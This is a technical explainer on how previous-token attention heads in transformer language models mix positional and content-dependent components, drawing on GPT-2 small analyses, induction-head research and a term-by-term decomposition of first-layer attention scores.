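# Positional and content-dependent components of previous-token head attention

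## What a previous-token head is and what it would mean for it to be purely positional

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, contain many attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. A previous-token head is an attention head whose attention falls, on average, mostly on the position just before the current one. In "the cat sat", for example, it carries information about "cat" to the position of "sat". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside trained networks, use these heads to help explain larger mechanisms. They usually treat the head as purely positional, meaning that it attends to the position one back whatever the words are. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how "positional" is defined.

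### How one head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a stored embedding of the token, and every layer of the network adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that each layer reads from and writes to. Halfway through the network, the vector for a token such as "sat" may hold much more than the token's identity, including information that earlier attention heads copied from other tokens.

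We number the tokens from zero and write $x_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$. For that token, a head does the following.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a weight matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and multiplies each token's vector by another matrix to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. The result, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$, is the attention score. (Models usually divide it by a constant, which makes no difference here.)
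3. It sets the score of every token after position $i$ to minus infinity. This is the causal mask, and it stops the model from seeing the tokens it has to predict.
4. It applies the softmax, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$, which turns the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
5. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each token, averages the values using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$.

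Suppose a head gives the current token a score of 1, the previous token 4 and the token two back 0. The softmax converts these scores to 4.7, 93.6 and 1.7 per cent of the attention. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave these percentages unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If the head scored the token two back 3 points higher, for example because of which word it is, the previous token's share would fall to about 71 per cent.

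Elhage and colleagues sort the weights into two circuits. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, which determines which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head copies from those positions. They illustrate the separation with a thought experiment. If we record all the attention patterns of an attention-only model and then run it again with those patterns frozen, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because the nonlinear step of computing the patterns has already been done.

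The claim that a previous-token head is purely positional concerns only its QK circuit. The output of the OV circuit always depends on content. The head is useful because it passes on which token came before, so its output has to differ when that token is "cat" rather than "dog".

### How a head can know where a token stands

Apart from the mask, nothing in these steps depends on token order. If the vectors held only token identities, a first-layer head would give two copies of "cat" the same score wherever they stood. Model designers add position information in several ways, and the choice affects how cleanly researchers can separate position from content.

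Much of the evidence about these heads comes from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. The residual stream then carries positional information along with everything else, and any later head can read or copy it.

Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) designed the model in *Shortformer* to avoid this mixing of word and position information. It adds position vectors at each layer, but only to the inputs of the queries and keys. The values get none, so position can affect where a head attends without being explicitly encoded in its output. Elhage and colleagues trained small models with a similar scheme, using sine and cosine position vectors. With such vectors, a shift along the text is equivalent to a rotation, so the QK weights can select any offset (the number of places from the query token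 back to the key token) by applying the corresponding rotation.

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position, rather than adding position vectors. In the dot product the two rotations combine, and the score becomes $q_i^T R(j-i)\, k_j$, where the rotation $R$ depends only on the offset. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) describes rotary encoding as the dominant choice in open-source language models. The queries and keys still come from the tokens, so in a rotary model the score multiplies content and position together from the start.

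Removing a model's position vectors does not remove all its information about position, because the causal mask also provides some. The token at position $i$ can attend only to itself and the $i$ tokens before it, so a head with equal scores everywhere gives each visible token a weight of $1/(i+1)$. The amount it copies from any one token therefore shrinks as the text goes on, and later layers can use that to roughly estimate position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that attention without position encodings can take the order of its inputs into account if it is masked, but not otherwise.

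### The induction circuit

Much of the interest in previous-token heads comes from their role in the induction circuit. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, a model with this circuit will predict "Lovelace" next, even if the pairing never occurred in its training data. This example assumes for simplicity that each name is one token.

When "Ada" appears again after an earlier "Ada Lovelace", two heads in different layers produce the prediction "Lovelace". At the first "Lovelace", a previous-token head copies "Ada" from one position back, so the residual stream there holds both "Lovelace" and a record that "Ada" preceded it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" forms its query from that token and its keys from the previous-token records. The query best matches the key at the first "Lovelace", the only token whose recorded predecessor is "Ada".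 The induction head's OV circuit then copies "Lovelace" into the prediction. In general, the two heads predict B after a sequence of the form A B … A.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain why one head cannot perform induction alone. A head's attention score depends on the two tokens it compares, but induction requires the score to depend also on a third, the one before the token the head attends to. They tested this explanation with "smeared key" models, in which each key is a blend of the current token's key and the previous token's, in proportions set by one trainable number per head. One-layer models with smeared keys became much better at using early tokens to predict late ones, which ordinary one-layer models never do. Deeper models improved sooner with smeared keys than without them.

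The smeared key is in effect a hand-built previous-token head. By design, it reaches exactly one place back on every input. The experiment is good evidence that a strict one-place shift is enough to make induction easy, but it doesn't show whether trained heads perform such a shift.

Elhage and colleagues use the same idealisation in their formula for the induction head's matching step, which contains an attention pattern that simply attends to the previous token. The head they found in their two-layer model, however, attends mostly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two back. After fixing a bug in their code, they also reported that two of the induction heads in that model draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post that grew out of work at Redwood Research, an AI safety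 organisation, says that the two-head circuit is only the minimal way to build an induction head, and that many more paths feed real induction heads, even in a two-layer model.

Some models may perform induction without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a mechanism in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies that occurrence's position vector, and the induction head then moves the position forward by one. This mechanism needs position vectors in the residual stream, so models built like Olsson and colleagues' own models, which lack them, cannot use it.

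### Three claims in one word

Calling a previous-token head positional may be a claim about its average attention, its attention pattern on every text, or how it computes its attention scores. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and people often treat evidence for one as if it supported the next.

The average claim is that, over many texts, the attention peaks at offset 1. This is the usual way to find such heads, but a head can meet this standard and still behave very irregularly. A head that puts all its weight on the previous token in nine texts out of ten, and on the first token in the tenth, averages 0.9 at offset 1. One of the heads that Elhage and colleagues call "primarily positional" attends to either the current token or the previous one. The average could be the same whether this head splits its attention in fixed proportions regardless of the tokens or chooses between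 the two positions largely based on the tokens.

The fixed-pattern claim is that, at a given position, the head distributes its attention in the same way whatever the text. The pattern cannot be the same at every position, because the token at position 0 has no predecessor and must attend to itself. Even if a head's scores depend only on the offset, its attention weights differ slightly at later positions because the softmax sums over more terms. In the models that Ruscio and colleagues studied, attention scores depended on absolute position mostly in the first five tokens, and only slightly after about the first 25.

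A measure of this kind appears in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), which scores each head by how much its attention varies and classes those with low variability as position-based. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies heads that concentrate on a single offset in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. A previous-token head is the case of offset 1. The paper finds that the concentration persists on randomly generated prompts. This is stronger evidence of positional attention than an average over normal prose, because random prompts break up the usual word pairs. However, a persistent peak does not show that the whole attention pattern stays fixed. In the example with scores of 1, 4 and 0, the previous token lost more than a fifth of the total attention to the favoured word, even though the peak did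 not move.

The position-only claim is that the head computes its scores from position information and nothing else. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) gives it a clean form, by writing the score as a sum:

$$s_{ij} = e(x_i)^T W_c\, e(x_j) + \varphi(i)^T W_p\, \varphi(j)$$

In this equation, $x_i$ is the token itself, $e$ is its content vector and $\varphi$ is a vector that depends only on position. The left-hand term is the content component of the score, and the right-hand term is the positional component. A position-only head has $W_c = 0$. Theorists often start from such a head. For example, *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) sets the content matrices to zero in its first layer, so each head there copies from a fixed number of places back regardless of the tokens. For trained models, *positional kernels of attention heads*,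 a post about GPT-2 small, defines the positional kernel as the pattern the softmax produces from the positional component alone. In the first layer, this is the pattern the head would have if every token in the text were identical. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) splits first-layer scores in a similar way and finds that the position terms favour nearby tokens.

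An attention pattern that stays the same across texts does not show that a head is purely positional. Suppose position gives the previous token a score of 20 and every other token 0, while content can raise or lower any score by up to 2. Even with a thousand other tokens, the previous token still gets over 99.9 per cent of the attention in every text. For most purposes, this content dependence does not matter.

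A head can also attend to the previous token by matching token identities. For example, a head in a later layer could have a query that contains the previous token's identity, copied there by an earlier head, and keys that contain each token's own identity. In text without repeated tokens, its best match is always one position back, so its attention pattern looks just like that of a purely positional head. But if "the" appears twice, then at the token after the second "the", the head's attention will split between the two copies. Distinguishing this head from a purely positional one requires testing it on text with repeated tokens, inspecting its weights, or intervening on its inputs.

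The equation also simplifies real models, which normalise each vector before passing it to a head. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the token has some influence even on the size of the positional part. *positional kernels of attention heads* treats this factor as close to constant in the first layer of GPT-2 small. It presents its kernels only as heuristics for later layers, where position information may itself depend on the text (which sentence a token is in, for example).

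A rotary model has no separate positional term to isolate. The nearest equivalent of the position-only claim is that the queries and keys, before rotation, are the same for every token, so only the rotation can vary. Cheng and colleagues report something close to this in the heads they studied, where the unrotated queries and keys point in almost the same direction whatever the token, and the differences between scores come almost entirely from the rotation. Content may still have some effect on the scores, and the size of that effect has to be measured.

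Whole heads may also be the wrong unit to study. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces and found that the pieces in attention layers typically span several heads. Previous-token behaviour is one of the computations they decompose this way. If this division is right, the position-only claim could be true of one piece of a head's QK weights but not of another.

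## What average attention patterns show and what they hide

The simplest way to find a previous-token head is to run many texts through a model, record each head's attention pattern, and average the attention from each token to the one before it. This takes one pass through the data and no analysis of the model's weights. The result depends on the score, the threshold and the texts, and researchers have made quite different choices for all three.

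### Two ways to score a head

Write $A_{ij}(x)$ for the attention weight $A_{ij}$ in text $x$, and $N$ for the number of query tokens that have a predecessor. The mean attention at offset 1 is

$$m = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \sum_{i \ge 1} A_{i,i-1}(x).$$

The main alternative is the peak share, the proportion of tokens on which offset 1 gets the largest weight:

$$p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \sum_{i \ge 1} \mathbb{1}\left[\, i-1 = \arg\max_j A_{ij}(x) \right].$$

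The peak share ignores the size of the peak. A head that always gives 34 per cent of its attention to the previous token and 33 per cent to each of two others has a peak share of 100 per cent and a mean of 0.34. Another head might give the previous token 95 per cent of its attention on four tokens out of five and nothing on the fifth. Its peak share is 80 per cent and its mean is 0.76. If we required a peak share of at least 90 per cent, we would accept the first head and reject the second, although the second gives the previous token more than twice as much attention on average.

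Attention to the first token of a text also complicates the scores. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* reports that 57 per cent of all attention in GPT-2 small goes to the first token, apparently as a default when no other token is relevant to a head. Suppose a head gives 0.5 to the first token, 0.45 to the previous token and 0.05 to the rest. Its mean at offset 1 is 0.45, but rises to 0.9 if we leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights.

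### How many previous-token heads GPT-2 small has

In an attention pattern drawn as a grid, with a row for each query token and a column for each key token, the weights at any one offset form a diagonal. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), the diagonal at offset 1, the previous token, has the largest average. This is a very loose standard, since it only requires that no other offset has a higher average. The ratio between each head's largest and second-largest diagonal averages separates the heads much more clearly. It is about 100 to 1 for L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) but only about 2 to 1 for L3H3, another of the model's main previous-token heads.

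Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, scored the same model on random tokens. They drew 100 tokens from the 20,000 or so lowest-numbered entries in the vocabulary, repeated the sequence to make 200, and averaged each head's attention to the previous token over 128 such sequences. L4H11 scored 0.988, followed by L3H7 at 0.533, L6H8 at 0.490 and L2H2 at 0.485. The tenth head, L3H6, scored 0.330. They labelled the top ten as previous-token heads without a cut-off score, and eight of these give the previous token less than half of their attention on average. Some of these heads also give the current token considerable attention. For example, L3H2 gives 0.408 to the previous token and 0.197 to the current one.

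An earlier study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), traced how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. It labelled just three heads, L2H2, L2H9 and L4H11, as previous-token heads for their part in that task. GPT-2 small may therefore have 69, ten or three previous-token heads, depending on the standard. It has two if a head must give the previous token more than half of its attention on random tokens. Only L4H11 is a clear case on every standard.

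The two rankings disagree about L3H3, which isn't in Yamagiwa and colleagues' top ten. The random text may explain this, but the rankings also use different scores. Comparing diagonals largely ignores attention to the first token, because that attention falls at a different offset for each query token and adds little to the average at any short offset. A head that often attends to the first token can therefore rank high by diagonals and still have a low mean.

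### Random tokens and natural text

A head that attends to the previous token only within common word pairs, such as "New" and "York", would score close to zero on random tokens because they break up those pairs, even if it scored well on ordinary prose.

Random sampling makes common tokens rare. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the previous token unless that token is a comma, and commas make up 5 per cent of ordinary text. Its mean attention to the previous token would be about 0.95 on that text. In a uniform draw from 20,000 tokens, a comma appears on average once in 20,000 places, so the mean on random tokens would exceed 0.999. Punctuation, line breaks and common function words are frequent in prose and nearly absent from random sequences, so a random-token score is very weak evidence of how a head behaves around them.

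Natural text includes these tokens in their usual proportions, but it makes it harder to tell why a head attends to the previous token. Neighbouring words tend to be related in meaning and grammar, so a head that follows those relations will often attend one place back. It is better to test on both random tokens and natural text, because a gap between the scores is a sign that content matters. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for their four-layer model with 67 million parameters, plotting mean attention at offset 1 for random tokens and for text from the model's training set. L1H1 was the clearest previous-token head, but only around 60 per cent of its attention went to the previous token. Several other heads also placed substantial attention there.

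### Counts in newer models

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used an attention threshold to identify previous-token heads in a range of open models, the largest of which use about a billion parameters per token. The inputs were 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, mostly random filler, in which the last token repeats an earlier one. For each head, Xu measured the attention from that last token to several kinds of position, including the previous token, and divided each measurement by a baseline for an ordinary position to get the head's selectivity. Xu counted a head as part of the previous-token circuit if its selectivity was highest for the previous token and at least 100.

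| Model | Heads in total | Heads that pass | Two most selective heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 8 | L3H5 (98 million), L6H3 (1.1 million) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 9 | L11H10 (10,477), L0H5 (654) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 8 | L8H10 (5,178), L0H1 (2,369) |

These figures cannot come from Xu's formula for selectivity. The formula's baseline is the attention each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly, which is 1/255 here. Attention cannot exceed 1, so selectivity cannot exceed 255. Xu probably divided by the head's actual average attention to other positions instead, as the paper does for a smaller model.

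Either way, the threshold is lower than it sounds. A selectivity of 100 means that the previous token gets about 39 per cent of the attention under the formula, but about 28 per cent with the measured baseline, because that baseline shrinks as the previous token's share grows. The measured baseline also exaggerates differences at the top of the scale. Xu reports selectivities of 27,776 and 81,792 for the leading heads of two smaller models, which would correspond to about 99.1 and 99.7 per cent of the attention.

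In each of three models with between 124 and 410 million parameters, Xu found one head that was far more selective for the previous token than the others, such as L4H11 in GPT-2 small. Xu suggests that each model may compress previous-token attention into a single, near-perfect head. The larger models fit this less well. Pythia 1B has two heads with selectivities above a million, and OLMoE's second most selective head has nearly half the selectivity of its first.

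Measuring from one position also introduces some error. Xu repeated the classification at five positions in the 124-million-parameter model, and seven of the model's nine previous-token labels held at all five. Most of the unstable labels among previous-token and current-token heads came from confusion between the two types.

Near-perfect scores also occur on natural text. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model and scored its 192 heads on 50 passages from TinyStories, a set of simple stories. The model's top three previous-token heads had mean scores of 0.971, 0.953 and 0.948. The authors had fine-tuned the model on such stories, and the passages were only 64 tokens long, so the heads may score lower on more varied text.

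### Two heads with the same average

A table of average attention by offset cannot distinguish a head with a fixed pattern from one whose pattern depends entirely on content if their averages are the same. For example, hypothetical head A always gives 0.6 of its attention to the previous token and 0.4 to the token two back. Head B gives all its attention to the previous token on 60 per cent of tokens and all of it to the token two back on the rest, with the words determining which. Both heads average 0.6 at offset 1 and 0.4 at offset 2.

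The peak share does separate them, at 100 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B, but it would also give 60 per cent to a head whose weights hovered around a tie. A more direct test is to measure how far a head's pattern moves from one text to another. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* defines attention variability as

$$V = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \left| A_{ij}(x) - \bar{A}_{ij} \right|}{2 \sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}(x)},$$

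where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all the texts. $V$ is the share of a head's attention that we would have to move, on average, to turn its pattern on a particular text into its average pattern.

Head A's attention never differs from its average, so its variability is 0. For head B, suppose the 60–40 split holds at every position. When B attends to the previous token, its weights differ from the average by $|1 - 0.6| + |0 - 0.4| = 0.8$. When it attends two tokens back, they differ by $|0 - 0.6| + |1 - 0.4| = 1.2$. The average difference is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.96$, and half of that gives a variability of 0.48.

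The measure compares texts at the same position, so differences in position cannot produce variability. If head B had instead alternated between the two offsets at odd and even positions, regardless of the words, its variability would be 0. A high value is therefore good evidence against a fixed pattern.

The mean does limit how variable a head can be. A weight that lies between 0 and 1 and averages $m$ can differ from its average by at most $2m(1-m)$ on average. The remaining weights average $1-m$ in total, so their differences can add at most $2(1-m)$. Half the sum of these two limits gives

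$$V \le 1 - m^2.$$

L4H11 has a mean of 0.988 on random tokens, so its variability on those texts cannot exceed about 0.024. If a head's mean is 0.6, its variability could be anything from 0 to 0.64. The average is therefore quite informative about a head like L4H11, but it is little help in judging whether a head like L1H1 in Bushnaq and colleagues' model has a fixed pattern. Most of the heads that researchers label in GPT-2 small are closer to L1H1.

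### L4H11 and grammar

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* measured variability in GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. It used only the first ten tokens of each sentence so that there was enough data at every position. It also left out attention to the first token. L4H11 had a variability of 0.004, which made it the most position-focused head in the model.

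This is strong evidence for a fixed pattern, but it comes from a narrow range of text. With the first token excluded, each sentence provides only eight positions from which the head could attend to the previous token. The openings of encyclopedia sentences also contain few repeated words and no long context. The paper notes that positional patterns appeared consistent across whole sequences, although the score does not measure that.

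The same study measured how well each head's attention follows grammatical dependencies, the links between words such as an adjective and its noun. The alignment score is the share of a head's attention, again excluding the first token, that connects two tokens with such a link. L4H11 had the highest score of all the heads, at 0.42, even though it is position-based. Such heads were expected to score poorly because their attention does not depend on the content of the text.

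There is no contradiction, because grammar and distance are related. In the Wikipedia sentences, two adjacent tokens have a 42 per cent chance of being in a dependency relation. The chance falls to 7 per cent at a distance of five tokens and 2 per cent at ten. A head that always attends to the previous token will have an alignment of 0.42 even if it is insensitive to grammar. L4H11 matches this base rate, which fits the positional explanation well. If it attended more strongly to the previous token when the two were grammatically linked, its alignment should be higher.

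A head's attention can closely follow a linguistic relation just because that relation usually holds between adjacent tokens. So if the study had measured only alignment, L4H11 would have looked like the model's best grammar head.

### Why the head looks there

How variable a head appears depends on which average it is compared with. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) average attention by token type instead of position. For the word "sat", for example, they calculate how much attention a head gives on average to "cat", "the" and every other token in the vocabulary. They then measure how much the head's output in a particular text differs from what these averages predict. The difference can be large even for a head that always attends to the previous token, because the word before "sat"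 changes from text to text. Positional heads did rank high on this measure, along with heads that track content. So a head with almost no variability by position can be highly variable by token type. Neither result identifies the information the head uses to compute its scores.

Each head in the *Through the Bottleneck* model computes a score by adding two dot products, one from 48 dimensions without position encoding and one from 16 dimensions with rotary encoding. In principle, a researcher could record the two separately and see which one favours the previous token. But S and colleagues classify heads by their attention patterns, which don't show the separate contributions because the softmax is applied to the sum.

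Well-chosen texts can rule out some explanations. In the sequences that Yamagiwa and colleagues used, every token in the second half has a copy 100 places earlier. In that half, a head that found the previous token only by matching its identity would split its attention equally between that token and its earlier copy. Its mean attention to the previous token over the whole sequence could therefore be no higher than about 0.75. L4H11 scored 0.988, so it cannot rely on identity matching alone.

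Very different mechanisms could produce L4H11's near-perfect diagonal. The head might compare GPT-2's position vectors itself, or it might use information that heads in earlier layers have moved from one token to the next. To distinguish these mechanisms, researchers have to examine the head's weights or change its inputs.

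## Splitting first-layer scores into position terms and token terms

A head's weights are easiest to study in the first layer of a model like GPT-2, where the input is a token embedding plus a position vector and no earlier layer has mixed the two. The attention score is a product of two such sums, so we can expand it into terms that involve only tokens, only positions, or both.

### Six terms in each score

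Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ for the position vector there. GPT-2 does not pass $e_i + p_i$ straight to the head. It first applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the entries by learned amounts. Everything except the division is the same operation for all inputs, so we can absorb it into the head's own weights. The head then in effect receives

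$$x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $e_i + p_i$.

GPT-2 also adds a learned constant vector, or bias, to every query and key, so $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. If we set $M = W_Q^T W_K$ and $b = W_K^T b_Q$, the score becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T M x_j + b^T x_j + q_i \cdot b_K.$$

The last part is the same for every key token, so it cancels in the softmax. The key bias therefore has no effect on where the head attends. Putting in the expressions for $x_i$ and $x_j$ leaves six terms, and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* uses them to analyse the first layer of GPT-2 small:

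$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^T M e_j + p_i^T M p_j + p_i^T M e_j + e_i^T M p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^T e_j + b^T p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

| Term | Numerator | What the numerator depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | $e_i^T M e_j$ | Both tokens |
| Position–position | $p_i^T M p_j$ | Both positions |
| Position–token | $p_i^T M e_j$ | The query's position and the key's token |
| Token–position | $e_i^T M p_j$ | The query's token and the key's position |
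| Token bias | $b^T e_j$ | The key's token |
| Position bias | $b^T p_j$ | The key's position |

The position–position and position-bias terms come closest to a positional component, and the token–token and token-bias terms belong to the content component. The two mixed terms do not fit neatly into either. The theorists' two-part formula for the score has no mixed terms because it uses one matrix for content and another for position. GPT-2 uses a single matrix $M$ for both, so the mixed terms are always present, and whether they matter depends on what the model learned.

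The bias terms exist only because GPT-2's queries have a bias. Llama 3 and Gemma 2, for example, have no biases in these layers.

### Why LayerNorm keeps the split from being clean

The split separates tokens from positions only in the numerators. The scale $\sigma_j$ in the denominators depends on the token and the position together, so changing the token at position $j$ changes even the position-bias term.

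Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, reports that at a fixed position in GPT-2 small, the length of $e_j + p_j$ varies by about 20 per cent in either direction, depending on the token. If the position terms contribute 5 points to a score at the average length, a token that makes the vector 20 per cent longer cuts this to about 4.2, and one that makes it 20 per cent shorter raises it to about 6.3. This gap of 2.1 points multiplies the odds of attending to a token by eight, even though both tokens have the same position vector.

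This variation is also related to token frequency. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* finds a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding, so rare tokens tend to have larger embeddings. A rare token's position terms should therefore shrink more than a common token's.

LayerNorm also changes the effect of adding a constant to all the position terms. The softmax would normally cancel the constant, but LayerNorm divides it by a different $\sigma_j$ for each token, so it no longer cancels.

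The position vector at position 0 has a far higher variance than the others. In heads where the undivided position score there is negative, dividing it by a large number brings it closer to zero. This boosts only the first token's score relative to the others, although in a long text the scores of nearby tokens can overtake it. The vector at position 1,023, the last that GPT-2 can handle, has an unusually low variance, and the position–position scores from there are nearly flat. The likely cause is a lack of training, since GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token.

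### The ramp and the wave

In GPT-2's first layer, the position-bias term rises roughly linearly with the key's position. It doesn't depend on the query, so it cannot represent the distance between query and key by itself. But the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so among the keys the head can attend to, the term is always highest for those nearest the current token.

The softmax then turns absolute position into offset. If the ramp rises by $a$ points per position, a token at position $j$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{aj}$, which equals $e^{ai} \cdot e^{-a(i-j)}$ for a query at position $i$. The factor $e^{ai}$ is the same for every key, so it cancels when the softmax normalizes the weights. The weight therefore depends only on the offset $i-j$ and falls by the same proportion with every step back. ALiBi, a scheme that some model designers use instead of position vectors,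 produces the same effect by subtracting from each score a penalty proportional to distance, but GPT-2 learned something similar without a built-in rule.

For a query at position 500, the position–position term rises and falls in waves along the text, but it too is high for nearby tokens. When *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* adds the two terms and applies the softmax, the waves almost disappear and most of the weight falls on nearby tokens.

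A ramp does not make a previous-token head, however, because it always gives more weight to the current token than to the previous one. Each step back multiplies the weight by $r = e^{-a}$. Far into a text, the current token gets a share of $1-r$ and the previous token gets $r(1-r)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $r = 0.5$. A gentler ramp spreads attention over more tokens, and a steeper one concentrates it on the current token.

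All ten heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled as previous-token heads in GPT-2 small gave the previous token an average attention weight of at least 0.33 on random tokens, so none of them can rely on a ramp alone. Something else must raise the previous token's score or lower the current token's. A position–position term that peaks at offset 1 could have this effect. So could a token–token term that lowers the score of any token identical to the query token, because the current token always matches itself. In that case, the head's attention to the previous token would depend on content.

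### Token pairs and common words

The heads L0H7 and L0H1 have similar position terms but very different token terms. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* computed token–token scores for a random sample of tokens. In L0H1 they range from −47 to 127 and are highest when the two tokens are the same. In L0H7 they range from −35 to 31 and are not higher for identical tokens.

GPT-2 divides these raw scores by 8 before the softmax, but a raw advantage of 100 still becomes 12.5 points, which multiplies the odds of attending to a token by about 270,000. L0H1's position–position scores vary by only about 40 raw points across most positions, so its token terms dominate. Yamagiwa and colleagues label L0H1 a duplicate-token head, which is a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token. On ordinary web text, the position terms predict L0H7's average attention to nearby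 tokens well, but they fail for L0H1.

L0H7's token–token term instead favours pairs that form words and names. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". With "iens" as the query, the highest-scoring key among all 50,257 vocabulary tokens is "sap", followed by "Al", as in "Aliens". The highest-scoring key for "Einstein" is "Albert", and for "yo" it is "Tok".

To check this across the vocabulary, the paper compared each head's token–token scores with the counts of adjacent pairs, or bigrams, in a large collection of web text. The measure was AUROC, which here is roughly the chance that a token that came before the query token in the text outscores a random one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. L0H7 averaged 0.88, the highest in the layer, followed by L0H11 at 0.81 and L0H6 at 0.79. L0H1 scored 0.40.

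In prose, L0H7's token–token term therefore adds to the preference for nearby tokens that its position terms already create. Apart from the effect of LayerNorm, though, the token–token term raises the score from "iens" to "sap" by the same amount whether "sap" is one place back or forty. The position terms keep the head from attending to a distant "sap".

The token bias, by contrast, raises or lowers a key's score regardless of the query. Its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68 in L0H7 and −0.31 in L0H1, so it tends to give common tokens lower scores than rare ones. If the previous token is a comma and the one before it is an unusual name, this term will probably give the name a higher score than the comma. A rank correlation does not measure the size of that difference, so we cannot infer from it whether the name would get the higher total score.

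### How much each term matters

A term can be large and still have little effect, for example if it is nearly the same for every key. To measure the effects, the paper removed one term at a time from the scores, applied the softmax again, and compared the altered pattern $P$ with the original pattern $Q$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

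The divergence is zero if removing the term changes nothing, and it grows as the patterns move apart. The token–token, position–position, position-bias and token-bias terms all had relatively large effects, while the two mixed terms had smaller ones. This supports the split, since only the mixed terms fit neither component. The first layer of GPT-2 is also far from position-only, because two of the four important terms depend on which tokens are present.

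Removing terms one at a time can hide a term's importance if another term has the same effect. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, and two terms each give the previous token a 10-point advantage. Removing either term leaves the previous token with more than 99.9 per cent of the attention, and the divergence is below 0.001. Removing both gives the three tokens equal weights, and the divergence is about 12. A small divergence therefore shows that removing a term changes the attention little while the other terms remain, but not that the term contributes nothing.

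### Positional kernels and content weights

Gibson groups the terms differently, by splitting only the key and leaving the query whole. The position part of the key, $P_{ij}$, and the content part, $E_{ij}$, each contribute to the score, and since the softmax raises $e$ to the power of that score, a sum of contributions becomes a product of weights:

$$A_{ij} \approx \frac{K_{ij}\, C_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i} K_{im}\, C_{im}}, \qquad K_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot P_{ij}}{8}\right), \qquad C_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot E_{ij}}{8}\right)$$

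$K$ is the positional kernel and $C$ is the content weight. If every key has the same content weight, $C$ cancels and the attention pattern is the kernel. Otherwise, each token's content weight scales its share of the kernel, and the denominator makes the results sum to one.

Because the query isn't split into position and token parts, this kernel includes the token–position term and can change with the current token. Gibson finds that it changes only a little, which is consistent with the small effect of the mixed terms. The kernel's shape as a function of offset also stays nearly the same across query positions.

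The formula is approximate because of LayerNorm. Up to a constant, and before multiplying by $W_K$, Gibson replaces the normalised input to the key with

$$\frac{e_j + p_i}{|e_j + p_i|} + \frac{p_j - p_i}{\sqrt{|p_j|^2 + c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the midpoint of the range of token-embedding lengths. The left-hand fraction is the input that the key token would produce if it stood at the query's position. The right-hand fraction corrects for where it actually stands, using a typical token length so that it does not depend on which token is there. That typical length can be quite wrong for a particular token, but for nearby keys $p_j - p_i$ is small, so the error is small too. The square root relies on token embeddings and position vectors being almost at right angles, and in GPT-2 small the cosine similarity between them is below 0.15.

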